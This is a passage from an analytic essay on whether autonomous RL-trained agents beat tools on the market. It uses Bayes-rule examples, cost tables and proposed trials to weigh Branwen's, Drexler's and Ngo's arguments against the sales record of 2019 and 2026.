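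A sceptic could reasonably object that Branwen meant agents that learn by RL, not PID controllers, so RL's troubles should count against those agents. But this turns a claim about what buyers want into a claim about a training method. Branwen had also conceded that RL is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, which is how most of the famous systems of the 2010s learned.

A shortage of products may mean only that a technology is at an early stage, so agents could be competitive without already being in use. *What will be left for us to work on?* distinguishes new capabilities, products that make them usable, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around them. In programming, people could do little with the new capabilities until companies built coding agents, and programmers then needed time to learn to use these agents well.

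The best reply is that some companies had strong reasons to adopt RL quickly. Google owned DeepMind, employed many of the world's best RL researchers and had plenty of work to automate. If it found few uses for RL, the systems of the time were probably not good enough. This argument is convincing for the agents of 2019, but the sceptical conclusion covers all agents, including those not yet built.

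The claim that few RL products existed is the best supported. Irpan used a narrow definition and counted two, but even a generous count would have found far fewer products using RL than using image classification.

### From the sales of 2026 to open-ended agents

One could point to the success of Claude Code and Codex to argue the opposite, that open-ended agents will eventually take over the market. This argument rests on three assumptions that need the same scrutiny: that products sold as agents really do act alone, that buyers prefer them to tools, and that the kind of system that wins on short tasks will also win on broad, long-term ones.

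Some products sold as agents are barely agents. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of AI agents in 2026* (2026), a developer's assessment, calls most of them "glorified prompt chains with a retry loop", meaning that they send a model a fixed series of requests and try again when one fails. This criticism does not apply to the leading coding agents, which experienced users often allow to work without approval.

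There is good evidence that buyers prefer agents for some tasks, since many customers could stop paying at any time and have not. But it would be more conclusive if prices covered costs and liability were settled.

The preference may also depend on the length of the task. *Agent economics*, a rough calculation of when agents are worth their cost, finds that they pay on tasks of less than a day with quick feedback, and rapidly become uneconomical on longer work that is harder to check. For agents to do projects lasting several weeks, it estimates that their half-life would have to reach at least 40 hours. The half-life is the length of task that an agent completes half the time. If failures occur at a steady rate, the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

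0.5^(t / half-life)

An agent with a half-life of 40 hours would complete 87% of eight-hour tasks but only 6% of projects that take a person four working weeks. Better models will have longer half-lives, and an agent that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. Even so, an agent could sell well for eight-hour tasks while attracting almost no demand for month-long ones.

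The step from short tasks to open-ended goals is the weakest part of the argument. Most agents on sale are services in Drexler's sense, because they fix a bug or write a report and then stop. *RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that’s good)* even treats the success of RL as evidence for the services model. It describes a business that painstakingly creates a benchmark for each problem and then uses RL to train a language model to solve it, and calls this "essentially a version" of Drexler's model. The trade in RL environments looks much like this, but laboratories use tasks from many environments to improve the same general model, as Ngo would have expected.

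People who expect open-ended agents to win can point out that users are requesting longer tasks and that personal agents such as Dots already have access to their users' email and money. Developers may also be able to assemble an open-ended agent from services. In the discussion of Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a critic of Drexler's proposal, asked what would stop somebody from connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and giving both access to the internet. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of Drexler's report adds that if services are less effective than open-ended agents, developers will be under pressure to build the agents.

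These are good reasons to expect people to try. Drexler also thinks that somebody will probably build open-ended agents unless others actively prevent it, so the existence of such an agent would not refute him. Stronger evidence against his view would be companies that let AI systems set their long-term direction and did consistently better than companies whose managers chose among an AI system's suggestions.

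### How much the record should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can show how much weight each part of the market record deserves. The following example is illustrative, and all its inputs are guesses. Suppose that exactly one of two explanations is true. Either a fundamental limit prevents RL from producing agents worth buying, or RL faces only a competence gap that better models can close. The odds in favour of the limit change as follows:

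new odds = old odds × P(evidence if there is a limit) / P(evidence if there is a gap)

By 2019, companies had few RL products. A limit would make this very likely, with a probability of perhaps 0.95. A gap would also make it likely, perhaps 0.80, because the technology was young. If the two explanations start at even odds, this evidence raises the odds of a limit from 1 to 0.95/0.80 = 1.19, so belief in the limit rises only from 50% to 54%.

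By 2026, companies were selling RL-trained agents widely. Suppose that, given the earlier shortage, the probability of these sales was 0.1 if there is a limit and 0.6 if there is a gap. The odds of a limit then fall from 1.19 to 1.19 × 0.1/0.6 = 0.20, or a probability of about 17%. The sales change the odds much more than the earlier shortage did because they are six times as likely if there is a gap as if there is a limit.

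Other inputs give different results:

| Change to the example | Belief in a limit after 2019 | Belief in a limit after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% |
| Initial belief in a limit is 80% | 83% | 44% |
| A gap makes few products by 2019 only 40% likely | 70% | 28% |
| A limit makes wide sales by 2026 30% likely | 54% | 37% |
| The limit applies only to open-ended agents, so wide sales are 50% likely | 54% | 50% |

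The sales of 2026 reduce belief in a limit in every row, but barely in the last. Someone who thinks RL can produce useful coding agents but never a reliable open-ended agent would have expected the coding agents to sell, so the market has not yet tested that view.

People can also easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose a sceptic in 2019 had treated the absence of RL products in each of ten industries as a separate piece of evidence, with the same probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80. The sceptic's belief in the limit would have risen from 50% to 85%. But many of these absences had the same causes, such as the huge number of trials that RL needed, so the ten industries together provided little more evidence than one.

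### What the record leaves out

The public record of RL and agents is also a biased sample. Irpan suspected that financial firms had good reasons to hide their results, since a profitable trading method loses its value when competitors copy it. Readers of a newsletter by Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, later debated a similar point about agents. One thought that any company making huge profits from agents would publicize it. Another replied that this would only encourage competitors to copy the company.

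Each is probably right about some companies. A firm that sells agents wants to publicize its customers' profits, but a customer may prefer to keep them quiet. If hidden successes were common before 2019, a shortage of visible products would have been likely even without a fundamental limit. In the example, raising that probability from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the first result from 54% to 51%.

Companies have even less reason to announce their failures. Microsoft, for instance, never said exactly why it closed Project Bonsai. Suppose 30 of 100 pilot projects succeed, and companies announce half of their successes and a tenth of their failures. The public will hear of 15 successes and 7 failures, so the success rate will appear to be 68% instead of 30%.

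Changing labels also distort the count. Huyen (2025) notes that engineers have used "agent" for many things, including conversational programs and RL systems. Huyen defines an agent as anything that can perceive its environment and act on it, which includes an ordinary thermostat. The label "RL" can also change, as it did for Google's 2018 cooling system.

Branwen even suggests that Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool, is a "secret agent". Google presumably tests changes on its users to increase use of the product, and millions of drivers follow its directions and send back traffic data. If this makes Google Maps an agent, one of the most successful tools in the world becomes evidence that agents are competitive, but only because the definition has changed. Under the narrower definition of acting without a person's approval, it is still a tool, because the driver decides where to turn.

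How widely RL appears to be used also depends on what is counted. The investment firm Greylock interviewed many leading companies for *RL in Real Life* and found that their own RL projects were still largely experimental. Yet companies that never train anything with RL may use RL-trained models every day. A survey would therefore find far more businesses that buy the products of RL than the few that practise it.

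Any verdict on agents also depends on when it is made. In 2025, Marcus's *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* cited a test in which agents failed at up to 70% of some tasks, and predicted that such problems would last for years. That fairly described many agents on sale at the time, but by early 2026 the sales of Claude Code had made it look dated.

### A more informative comparison

The best test of whether buyers prefer agents would be for a company to sell the same model in two versions, one that prepares each action and waits for approval, and one that carries out the whole task. The company would assign customers to the versions at random and keep the software and tasks otherwise the same. After several months, the customers would choose which version to keep and pay its full price.

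The existing evidence does not quite allow a fair comparison between agents and tools. Claude Code's users choose how much to approve, and those who trust it may have easier tasks or more experience. Cursor uses different models for its suggestions and its coding agent, and the two do different work. Cursor's live test of Composer did not include a tool for comparison.

The comparison would have to count everything the buyer pays for. In this invented example, the person who uses the tool spends 30 minutes on each task, and the person who supervises the agent spends five:

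| Average cost per task | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $2 | $8 |
| Staff time at $60 an hour | $30 | $5 |
| Mistakes at $500 each | $5 (1% of tasks) | $15 (3% of tasks) |
| Total | $37 | $28 |

The agent is cheaper by $9. But if the seller had been losing $12 on each task and raised the price to cover its costs, the agent would cost $40 and the tool would be cheaper. The tool would also be cheaper, by $1, if prices stayed the same but each mistake cost $1,000.

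Liability determines whether sellers and buyers consider these costs. If the seller has to pay for the agent's mistakes, it will probably add about $15 to the price, and buyers will weigh the risk when they choose. If the cost falls on strangers, such as the owners of a website that an agent damages, both the seller and the buyer may ignore it. The agent could then outsell the tool even though it costs society more.

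Open-ended agents would need a different trial. The same model might run several hundred small online shops. In half, it would set the strategy itself, and in the other half it would propose several strategies each month and the owner would pick one. Drexler would expect the owners' choices to reduce the shops' performance only slightly. Ngo would expect the shops where the model set the strategy to perform better once its judgement was better than the owners'.

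Such a trial would need many shops, because luck has a large effect on a small business's profits. It would also have to run for years to test long-term planning. Even then, it might not reveal the worst risks. If the agent did something disastrous in one shop out of 10,000, there would be a 90% chance that no disaster would occur in a trial with 1,000 shops, and an insurer would still have to guess what to charge.
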